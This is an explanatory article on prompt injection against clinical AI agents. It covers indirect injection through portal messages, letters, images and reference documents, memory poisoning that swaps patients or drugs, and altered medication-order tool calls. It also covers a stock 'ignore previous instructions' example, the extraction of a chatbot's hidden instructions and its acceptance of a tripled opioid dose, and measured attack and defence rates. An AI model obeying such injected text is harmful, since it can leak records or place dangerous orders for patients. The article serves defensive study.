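# Prompt Injection Through Clinical Content and Independent Validation of AI Tool Calls

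## Clinical agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A clinical AI agent is a large language model that pursues a healthcare task by repeatedly choosing and calling software tools, such as those that search a patient's laboratory results, draft a medication order or send a message. Much of the text the agent reads comes from people its operator cannot vouch for, such as patients writing through a portal or staff at an outside clinic. Prompt injection is text that someone puts into a model's input to change its behaviour against the wishes of its user or operator. Because it can lead an agent to order a drug or disclose someone's records, where a chatbot would only give a bad reply, the software that carries out the model's requests matters as much as the model.

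### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it carries out the actions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The program written to run the agents is only about 300 lines long, which makes the process easy to follow. At each turn, the software sends the model its instructions, the full history of the run so far and a description of every available tool. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, such as the patient identifier or the dose. The software runs the function, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. A task needed 27 tool calls on average.

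The history only grows, so a clinical note that the agent opens at step 3 is still part of the input at step 20. A sentence in that note can therefore affect a much later tool call, even one that seems unrelated.

The tools in PhysicianBench operate on an electronic health record (EHR), the system that stores patients' records and lets clinicians place orders. They access it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface that the major EHR vendors support. FHIR represents each item in the record as a "resource" of a certain type, such as an Observation for a test result or a MedicationRequest for a medication order.

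One task concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of adrenal hormones. She has written through the patient portal about fatigue and unstable blood pressure. To read her sodium level, the agent searched for Observations with her record number and 2951-2, the standard laboratory test code for sodium. The search returned one entry, 135.1 mmol/L, and did not change her record. To change her hydrocortisone, an agent would instead send a request to create a MedicationRequest with the patient, drug, dose and frequency, and the server would store a new order.

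The 14 tools that Liu and colleagues gave the agents are reasonably representative of what a clinical agent can be equipped to do.

| Tool | What it does | Main arguments the model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Nine search tools | Read demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, clinical notes and existing requests | Patient, code, date, status |
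| Create MedicationRequest | Orders a medication | Patient, drug name, dose, frequency |
| Create ServiceRequest | Orders a test or a referral | Patient, service code and name, priority, reason |
| Create Appointment | Books a visit | Patient, practitioner, start, end |
| Create Communication | Sends a message | Patient, message text, recipient, sender |
| File writer | Saves a note or plan | File path, content |

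The right-hand column needs the most attention because the model supplies every value in it, including whose record to open and, for a message, who the sender is.

### What clinical agents do in 2026

The best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three of three attempts. These figures are from spring 2026, and newer models have since come out. Agents often failed by writing the correct action in the note but never creating the order. An agent that cannot finish a difficult work-up can still send a well-formed order for the wrong drug, so a middling score offers no protection against misuse.

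Other simulations have gone better. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent named MIRA on emergency department cases in a sandboxed EHR, a copy isolated from live care. Using 11 tools with more than 85,000 options in total, MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs and arranged admissions. It diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, while board-certified physicians working under the same conditions were correct 78.1% of the time.

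Hospitals have been slower to let AI agents take clinical actions. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, executives described agents that sort IT tickets, answer staff questions and confirm appointments, and Mass General Brigham's chief information officer said the health system had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. The AI tools that clinicians use at scale mostly read patient records. For example, a doctor at Duke University Health System can type a question about one patient into Scout, which searches the notes, results and medications in several steps and returns a written answer with a citation for each claim. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months, with access for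 about 8,300 provider accounts from July 2026.

Utah has gone further with a state pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. The patient answers clinical questions online, and if the system finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The pilot covers about 190 drugs and excludes pain and ADHD medication. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they go out, and oversight then loosens in stages. From January to September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to the company's reports to the state, cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months,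 reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. That figure measures clinical judgement on ordinary requests and does not show how the system would respond to a patient who tried to manipulate it, a concern critics raised at the launch.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish three kinds of attack that people often confuse. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile instruction. In their example, a user tells a poorly secured system with access to patient records to ignore previous instructions and list every patient with HIV. In jailbreaking, the user also types the attack, but tries to get around the model's own safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous medical advice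 as role-play or fiction so that the model will answer what it would otherwise refuse.

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the system, by writing text that the model will later read on another person's behalf. Goh and colleagues note that such text could be in imported clinical notes or outside documents. The user in that case is an honest clinician making a reasonable request, so login requirements and well-behaved staff do not prevent the attack.

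In *Prompt injection attacks*, a general practitioner's commentary, Armitage (2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email whose text made Copilot pass the recipient's private information back to the attacker when it processed the email. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customer was affected. Armitage is concerned about the next step, an agent in a GP practice that reads incoming letters and arranges investigations and appointments based on them.

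### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a clinic's website finds patients by pasting whatever a visitor types into the surname box straight into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL there and make the database run it, perhaps returning the whole table. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately to fill the gap. The database then never treats the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

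The comparison with SQL injection is useful because in both attacks someone supplies data and the system acts on it as an instruction. A developer who has learned never to paste a stranger's text into a command already has the right suspicions. But the comparison also suggests that prompt injection must have a similar fix. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, disputes this and calls the comparison dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model has one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it predicts the next. That sequence contains the operator's rules, the clinician's request and the text of a scanned letter.

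Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the letter as data and training the model to give the operator's instructions priority. These measures do not create a separate channel for instructions, because the label is more text in the same sequence and the training only makes some continuations more likely than others. Developers also cannot stop the letter from influencing the output without making the agent useless for reading letters. The problem is worse with clinical documents than with most others because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as "stop the ibuprofen" or "repeat the potassium in a week".

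David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof about all future ones. The resulting advice is to assume that some injected text will get through and to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that limits what the system can do. Unlike a prompt, a tool call has separate slots for the function and its arguments, much as a parameterised query separates the command from its data. A program can therefore inspect each slot as it would inspect a value from a web form.

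### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different precedent, the "confused deputy", which is a program that can be steered into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, named it as the debugging output file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

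Nobody had broken a rule that the system could check. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler, which worked with authority from both the customer and the company and could not keep the two apart. Blocking certain file names would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and the list of sensitive files would keep changing.

An agent is in the same position as the compiler, because its access comes from the hospital or the clinician but the text that shapes its requests may come from anyone. The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with a small medical assistant. The user logs in as patient 1, and the assistant has a tool that fetches the history of whichever patient number the model supplies. At first, the user could get another patient's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a line to the model's instructions restricting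 it to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the user supplied a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment that the analysis required the full history of patient 2, the assistant retrieved and printed that history. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so the demonstration doesn't show how often current models would comply. The flaw is in the tool, which would return another patient's record to any model that supplied that patient's number.

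Quarkslab's remedy was to have the tool take the patient number from the login session and ignore any number the model supplied. An attacker could still steer the model just as easily, but gained nothing by doing so. David C argues that a programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the repair has to be made outside the model.

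Tool calls are easy to validate in a patient portal because a patient should see only one record. A hospital doctor, however, may properly open hundreds of charts and prescribe almost anything. If text in an outside letter leads the agent to order the wrong dose for that doctor's own patient, the order still passes a permission check. To catch the error, a validator (code that allows, rejects or holds a tool call before it runs) must check more than the user's permissions.

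### Wrong answers and wrong writes

A wrong answer does harm if somebody believes it, and clinicians under time pressure do believe wrong answers. But a reader can still catch the error first, since a Scout user who doubts a claim can open the citation, read the source note and discard the answer. Reading an answer can itself do harm, as the Quarkslab example shows, because no correction can undo one patient seeing another's history.

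When an agent writes an error to a patient's record, no one reviews it first. Other programs can then use the entry, and people who read it later have no particular reason to ask how it arose, because it has the same form as any other. In PhysicianBench, the server keeps each order that an agent creates, and a later search of the patient's medications would return it alongside doctors' orders. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) make the general point in *AI agents in clinical practice* that a standalone model may produce one flawed output, while an agent's errors can spread through a chain of dependent actions before a human steps in.

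In one run, with no attacker involved, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook the woman's adrenal insufficiency for a different form of the disease and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that she did not need and that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. An endocrinologist reading the written plan could cross out the recommendation, but one more tool call would have made it an order.

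## How patient text reaches an agent and changes its tool calls

When a clinician asks an agent one question, the agent often receives dozens of pages that the clinician has never read. This happens in ordinary use, without an attacker, with an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the software assembles each prompt. It starts with the date, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's allergies, conditions, medications and immunisations. It then filters out uninformative signed documents from the patient's record and adds the text of up to 20 others, stopping at 50,000 characters (roughly 8,000 words). It can also add the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports from other care providers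 in the region. Many of these are PDFs, which a program converts to text.

In five months of 2025, 1,028 people at the Brussels hospital held 14,910 conversations with the assistant. Each answer links to its sources, but by the time a physician opens one, the model has already read every document, including any hostile sentences. The damage would probably be limited to a bad answer or a bad draft note, because the hospital built the assistant to inform clinicians and not to intervene in care, and the EHR restricts its access to the selected patient and to what the user may see. An agent with ordering tools could read the same documents and act on them.

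### Routes into the prompt

Hospitals set up their software differently, so the entries below describe typical arrangements.

| Route | Who can write there | Would staff see the text? | How long it lasts | Whose permissions the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal message or intake form | The patient, or anyone with the patient's login | Usually, though software may read it first | As long as the clinic keeps the message | The staff member or service account handling the inbox |
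| Uploaded or faxed document | The patient, or anyone who can send the clinic a fax | The visible page, if someone opens it | Years, once someone files it | The clinician working on the chart |
| Image with embedded text | Whoever made or altered the file | Not if the text is too faint or small | As long as the image | The clinician working on the chart |
| Referral letter or copied note | Staff elsewhere, and anyone whose words they copied | Often only in part | Years, and longer if people keep copying it | Any clinician treating the patient |
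| Reference document | Editors of the hospital's library, or any web publisher | Rarely | Until someone removes it | Any clinician who asks a related question |
| The agent's stored memory | Any user, if users share the memory | Almost never | Until someone deletes it | The next user with a similar question |

Portal messages are patients' most direct route to an agent. BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine in St. Louis receive more than 5 million a year. According to WashU IT, an Epic tool reads each incoming message, looks at relevant parts of the record and drafts a reply, which a member of the care team must review before it is sent. The reviewer may not be the patient's doctor. Guidance from AAMC, the association of US medical schools, suggests sending messages to shared staff pools and separating out refill requests. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026)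 describes one such arrangement, in which each department has a clinical pool and an administrative pool, and renewals follow set protocols. The person who sees a refill request may therefore know little about why the patient takes the drug.

Patients do not always write these messages alone. At Vanderbilt Health, an AI assistant asks the patient a few follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message, which the patient can edit freely, VUMC News reports. A message that reads like a tidy clinical history is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked it. Epic has also connected its patient-facing assistant to the one clinicians use. The patient's assistant talks with the patient before a visit, and the two programs then draw up a list of topics for the physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*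 (2026). The patient's words then influence the clinician's software through a paraphrase.

A person reading an uploaded document sees the page, while the model receives the text that a conversion program extracts, which may include words too small or pale for a person to notice. Forms add another difficulty because the clinician wants the model to follow the document's instructions. In one real prompt that Yeh and colleagues collected, a user of Scout, Duke's record search tool, asks it to fill in an uploaded questionnaire from the patient's record. Each blank on such a form requests private data, so an extra one added by a dishonest sender would look like the others.

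There is less evidence on images. *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare* (Cheek, 2026), a blog post from the security company Flare, describes oncology researchers who hid prompts in medical images that were too faint for a radiologist to see but legible to a model. This attack requires the model to receive the image itself, not just the radiologist's report.

Letters and notes from other organisations are harder to avoid because agents are most useful for reading them. More than 300 healthcare organisations use Epic's AI summaries, which can include notes from other providers. In a survey cited by Fierce Healthcare, 68% of users said that summaries with outside notes had highlighted information they would not otherwise have found. This benefits patients, but it also means the software was reading text that those users would have missed.

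Text can also lose its origin when it is copied into another record. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) names clinicians' copying from earlier notes and other systems as a route for prompt injection against medical AI. A patient's claim can end up in a progress note under a doctor's signature. Software can also cause this loss. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal pilot. SC Media reports that most of the manipulations lasted only one session, but a falsely raised opioid dose could carry over into the visit note, which went to a human clinician for approval. The clinician would see the dose in a standard clinical format, with no indication that it came from the chatbot's user.

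A false reference document can affect more patients than a false letter about one patient, because a false dosing guideline can mislead the agent about everyone who takes the drug. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases for prompt injection, treats reference documents as a separate route, in which the attacker's text sits in material the software looks up to help answer a question. The Brussels assistant searches the hospital's procedures and a selected part of the medical literature, so an attacker would need either access to the staff library or a paper included in that selection. An agent that searches the open web can retrieve text that anyone has published.

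However the text arrives, the agent reads it while acting with someone else's authority. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorisation software checks each request against a single identity, typically the most recent caller, even when a person has delegated to one agent and that agent to another. Whoever wrote an outside letter is not in that delegation chain, so checking the chain cannot account for them.

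### Poisoning an agent's memory

Some agents save their past runs and reuse them as examples. EHRAgent, a research system that answers questions about patients by writing code to query a database, stores each question with the reasoning and code it generated. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar records and imitates them. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can corrupt this memory just by asking questions, if all users share it.

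The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false note that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. The agent repeats that claim in its reasoning, answers with B's data and saves the run to memory. The attacker then asks the question again with a shorter version of the note. The agent retrieves its earlier run, copies the reasoning and saves the new run too. After several rounds, the question no longer includes the note, and the memory contains runs in which a normal question about A leads to B's data. When a different user later asks a normal question about A, the agent retrieves those runs and follows them, even though that user hasn't opened a suspicious document.

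Dong and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on two hospital databases, mixing 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones for each pair of patients or drugs. The agent later followed the attack's false reasoning in 57% of questions about the targeted patients. The figure was 90% when the attack aimed to swap one medication for another.

These tests began with a nearly empty memory, which a busy hospital would not have. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap with one pair of patients and 50 different wordings. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six genuine records stored, two about the targeted patient, it worked less than 7% of the time. On a small Llama model, the success rate fell from 53% to zero. Genuine records about patient A resemble a new question about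 A more closely than the poisoned ones do, so the agent retrieves them instead. The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records at a time and the attacker asked more questions, and success rose again to 38% and 27%.

Dong and colleagues also saw dilution, but only for patient swaps, whose success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100. Medication swaps stayed above 80%. A full memory therefore seems to hinder patient swaps reasonably well but medication swaps poorly. Both studies used old models, so the percentages are a weak guide to current agents. The vulnerability comes from letting an agent learn from runs that nobody has checked.

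Screening the memory with another model has had mixed results. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to look specifically for patient swaps, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 123 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each record for trustworthiness before storing it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records it considered, leaving the memory empty, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the maximum score to 82 records, 54 of them attacks. Giving each user a separate memory would stop users from writing directly into each other's, but Dong and colleagues warn that an attacker could still take over an account.

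The attacker in these experiments must be able to query the agent, and in a hospital usually only staff can do that. A patient might be able to attack indirectly if an agent used by staff saved whole runs that included the patient's messages.

### A metformin refill and two altered calls

A fictional patient, number 1001, takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, at 500 mg twice daily. The patient sends a portal message asking for a refill and attaches a letter from an outside clinic. The agent reads the message, the letter and the chart, then calls a tool that creates a medication order. The tool resembles the one Liu and colleagues gave their agents, with added fields for the pharmacy and order status.

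The correct call is:

```
create_medication_request
  patient:     1001
  medication:  metformin tablet
  dose:        500 mg
  frequency:   twice daily
  pharmacy:    PH-17   (on file for patient 1001)
  status:      draft
```

A draft waits for a clinician to approve it, whereas an active order is already in force.

Altered call A has five wrong values:

```
create_medication_request
  patient:     1002
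  medication:  metformin extended-release tablet
  dose:        5,000 mg
  frequency:   twice daily
  pharmacy:    PH-42   (a real pharmacy)
  status:      active
```

Altered call B has one:

```
create_medication_request
  patient:     1001
  medication:  metformin tablet
  dose:        1,000 mg
  frequency:   twice daily
  pharmacy:    PH-17   (on file for patient 1001)
  status:      draft
```

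The dose in call B comes from a false statement in the letter that a specialist raised it.

Call A would be dangerous, since 5,000 mg twice a day is several times the usual daily maximum. It is still well formed, because patient 1002 exists, the extended-release tablet is a real product and PH-42 is a working pharmacy. An attacker would need some inside knowledge to supply a valid patient number and pharmacy, and a real attack would more likely change one or two values than five. Call B requires no inside knowledge. Many people with diabetes take 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, so a doctor glancing at the draft would have little reason to question it.

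### How the call goes wrong

The most obvious change is a call to the wrong tool. In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave medical agents a web search tool and an email tool, then planted text on simulated web pages. The user had asked only for medical information, but the text told the agent to email the user's conversation history to an outside address. In the refill example, a similar attack would have the agent send patient 1001's history to a stranger, whether or not it also processed the refill.

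An attacker can also change a tool's arguments without changing which tool the agent calls. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of defences against indirect injection, classes either change as a compromise but ranks a hijacked tool as more severe than a manipulated argument. In medicine the reverse could easily be true, because an order placed with the right tool but ten times the dose can injure someone, while an unwanted appointment is a nuisance.

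*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses a simple test to isolate changes to a tool call's arguments. The user makes a harmless request, and a tool returns a result containing a planted wrong value, such as a different email address. The attack succeeds if the model copies that value into its next call. Without a defence, the model did so 88% of the time. About 98% of its calls were valid JSON, the usual format for structured data, so checking the format would reveal very little.

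*CounterSteer* also tracks contamination, in which injected text leaks into a legitimate call that the attacker was not targeting, but does not count it as a compromise. A hospital might count it, because an injected sentence from the letter could end up in a referral or a message to the patient, where it would be read as the clinic's own words.

Tool calls can contain more kinds of wrong values in health records than in email. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in correct agent runs on tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of EHR work. Some changed an argument by substituting another real patient, multiplying or dividing a dose by ten, keeping a number but changing its unit, or using a valid code for the wrong drug, test or referral. Others were misreported results or orders that contradicted a result. Because Ghafouri planted the errors,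 they show what a bad call can look like but not how often injected text produces one.

Ghafouri also planted errors of omission, which are harder to notice. In 38 runs, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory check that should come before an order but left the order and the final answer unchanged. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38. In other runs, the agent reported an order as placed when no order existed. An omission can be as harmful as a wrong order. For example, Ghafouri's rules assign the highest level of potential harm to skipping magnesium replacement when the patient's magnesium is very low.

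Something similar could happen with the refill. Metformin can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function, so a careful agent would look up the latest kidney test before renewing it. If the letter falsely says that the outside clinic checked the patient's kidneys last week, the agent might skip that search. Its refill call would still match the correct one shown above, so the missing step would be visible only in the sequence of earlier calls.

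When the letter contains a false clinical premise, as in Call B, the agent's only mistake is believing it. The agent chooses the right tool, looks up what it should, and copies the dose accurately from the most recent source.

### Text that instructs and text that persuades

Much of the early work on prompt injection studied text that orders the model to do something, such as ignore its task or send data somewhere. Persuasive text instead makes a claim about the patient or medicine, and the model draws the harmful conclusion itself. Sakib and colleagues tested both kinds by ending a patient's record with one passage that argued for a wrong answer to a medical question. Two of their eight attacks instructed the model, and six tried to persuade it.

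In one case, an AI system recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection, for a newborn exposed to HIV. Adding a single note that cited expert consensus changed the recommendation to reassurance, which would leave the baby untreated. Sakib and colleagues then tried existing defences. The best defence against each attack stopped both attacks that used instructions, but the consensus note still succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another. The note contained no command for a defence to detect, and it read like something a clinician might write. An attacker could write it without knowing the patient's findings.

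Mindgard's test of the Doctronic chatbot shows why a false claim can be hard for a model to reject. The researchers first got the chatbot to reveal parts of its hidden instructions, which showed that its knowledge stopped at June 2024. They then gave it fake guidance, dated later than that, from a made-up authority, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026). Nothing in the model's training could contradict an announcement made after its knowledge stopped. The chatbot accepted 30 mg every 12 hours as a standard OxyContin dose, which Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes as triple the typical level for most adults.

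This was a direct attack, since the researchers were the chatbot's users, and it did not produce a prescription. Doctronic's co-chief executive told MedCity News that the Utah system works differently because it takes medications from the patient's record, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed and cannot change a dose. Mindgard tested only the public chatbot, so its results don't show whether that account is accurate. But if a system relies on the record, a false dose in an outside letter becomes more dangerous once someone has copied it into the medication list.

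The letter in the metformin example has the same advantage as Mindgard's invented guidance. It describes a supposed visit to another clinic, so the model has no prior information about it and the patient's chart may contain nothing to contradict it. An agent that ignored all such letters would keep renewing outdated prescriptions, because specialists do raise metformin doses and write to tell the patient's usual doctor.

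Whether someone could reject the text without knowing the facts is a more useful distinction between the two kinds than grammar. A passage in a referral letter that tells an AI system to open another patient's chart is suspicious whoever wrote it, but rejecting the claim about the specialist requires finding out whether the specialist raised the dose. Grammar is unreliable because clinical letters are full of legitimate instructions, and the memory attack on patient numbers relied on a false statement about where the hospital kept its data.

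Call B could happen without an attacker. The order would be the same whether the patient altered the letter to get a higher dose or the outside clinic put another patient's dose in it by mistake.

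## How often injected text works, and what filters and training achieve

Published success rates for prompt injection in medicine range from under 2% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the age of the models and in what each research team counts as a success, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the experiment was done. Nearly all the medical experiments also test only what the model writes and don't let it place orders.

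### Consultations and medical images

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest success rates, 94.4%. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot over six turns, for example about a severe cough or nausea in pregnancy. When the patient asked for treatment at the third turn, the researchers' software added hostile text to the message before the model received it. In the less dangerous scenarios, the text used the patient's details to promote something dubious, such as red ginseng for diabetes. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines. The attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn.

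The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now well out of date. Each went through every scenario three times with the added text and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues. With the text, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues, which is the 94.4% figure. Without it, they did so in 4 of 108. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made the unsafe recommendation in every attacked dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku resisted 6 of 36 attacks, including all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. By the sixth turn, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues.

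In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on the flagship models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five runs out of five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four. These results show that the attack can work, but five runs are too few to estimate how often, since five out of five is compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that inserted hidden instructions before the patient's first message. The model therefore received them as the user's own words, which developers train models to follow. An instruction in a faxed letter should carry less weight with the model.

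*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested injected text placed in or around medical images. The researchers collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, and asked four models from 2024 to describe each one. The injected text told the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumours without an attack and 89% with one, and the researchers treated the increase, 67 percentage points, as the attack success rate. The rate was 51% for Reka Core, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33% for Claude 3 Opus.

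Faint or tiny lettering worked about as well as plainly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defenses, an instruction to behave ethically and a second copy of the model that checked for malicious content and could replace the first answer. Neither defense helped on three of the four models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

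### Obeying injected text and causing harm

Lee and colleagues counted ginseng for diabetes and thalidomide in pregnancy equally as successful injections. A hospital would also want to know how many of the successful injections could seriously injure someone, which can be far fewer than the total.

*MPIB* tested 13 models on clinical questions, with hostile text placed either in the question or in a retrieved document. A judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, where 2 or more counted as a successful attack and 3 or more as severe harm. When the hostile text was in the question, the rates of successful attacks and severe harm were fairly close, at 79.1% and 68.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B. When it was in a document, that model's rates were 59.4% and 1.6%. In many of the models, document attacks changed an answer's framing, citations or formatting more often than they produced dangerous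 instructions.

The gap was much smaller for some models. MMed-Llama-3-8B, which its developers had tuned on medical text, scored 92.2% and 64.1% with poisoned documents. Medical training evidently did not prevent false guidelines from affecting its answers.

A defence can also reduce severe harm without reducing the attack success rate. With MedGemma-27B, a stricter system prompt that put its own instructions above retrieved text left the success rate for document attacks at 56.2% but cut the rate of severe harm from 26.6% to 10.9%. A developer who measured only the success rate would have missed this benefit. The same prompt raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 57.8% to 75.0%.

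Both of these rates measure harm, not whether the model complied with the injected instructions. Tests of an agent with tools should also measure compliance, because the agent could send a patient's history to a stranger and still write a medically correct answer.

The absolute percentages in *MPIB* are rough. The judge model's rating was unreadable for about 27% of attacked cases, and the researchers counted these as unsafe, which may inflate the higher figures. When other models re-rated the document attacks, their ratings of severe harm matched the first judge's in only 75% to 79% of cases. The researchers also supplied the poisoned document directly in every test, so the rates do not account for the chance that a search would miss it.

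### Several models reading one record

In medical multi-agent systems, several copies of a model play different clinicians and discuss a case before answering. Sakib and colleagues tested two of these systems, MDAgents and MedAgents. MDAgents rates the complexity of each case and assigns it to one clinician or a team, while MedAgents has a group of specialists discuss it until they agree. The copies answer questions but do not act on patient records, so "agent" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in clinical AI.

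Sakib and colleagues tested their eight attacks on 591 questions from the US medical licensing examination. In each test, the injected passage supported a wrong option picked at random. They counted an attack as successful only if the system answered correctly without the passage and switched to that wrong option with it. This definition is stricter than Lee and colleagues' because it excludes questions that the model would have answered wrongly anyway.

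With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded more often against the team of agents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

Discussion between models corrects a mistake when the models make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. In these attacks, every model had read the same injected passage. In the MDAgents teams running on Llama, most members agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases before the attack and in almost two thirds after it, nearly always on the attacker's answer. Earlier research on teams of models usually corrupted one member and left the others with clean input, whereas a poisoned patient record corrupts the input to every member. The second model in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment had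 much the same problem, since it received the same image as the first.

The same attacks also had different success rates on the two underlying models. In MDAgents, a crude command to ignore instructions and give the attacker's answer worked on Llama 99.8% of the time, and citing an invented study in a leading journal worked 74.6% of the time. On Qwen, these attacks worked 57.6% and 23.7% of the time. A role-play command worked 97.1% of the time on Llama but only 6.6% of the time on Qwen.

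### Warnings, detectors and trained resistance

Sakib and colleagues then added seven existing defences to the same systems. The table gives the results for MDAgents, averaged over all eight attacks, with their own method in the last row.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeed, Qwen | Attacks that succeed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning | Tells the model that the data may try to change its instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
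| Repeated task | States the task again after the data | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the data begins and ends | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | A small classifier flags suspicious input | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | A model trained to detect injected text flags the input | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | A model finds injected text and removes it | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | A Llama model trained to ignore instructions in data | | 54.7% |
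| Findings check | Tests the record's clinical judgments against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Delimiters slightly worsened results for both models, and the warning helped only Qwen. This is roughly what we would expect if the warning is just more text in the same sequence as the attack.

The detectors have better averages, but their results differ sharply by type of attack. PromptGuard 2 stopped both attacks that gave the model an instruction every time, but had no effect on the six that tried to persuade it. The invented journal study, for example, succeeded in 74.6% of cases on Llama both with and without the detector. PromptArmor did somewhat better because it asks a full language model to find the injected text. It caught nearly every passage in which a self-described specialist told the reader the answer. But when Sakib and colleagues ran PromptArmor on the texts from *MPIB*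 and MedMisBench, another set of misleading medical passages, it flagged none of them.

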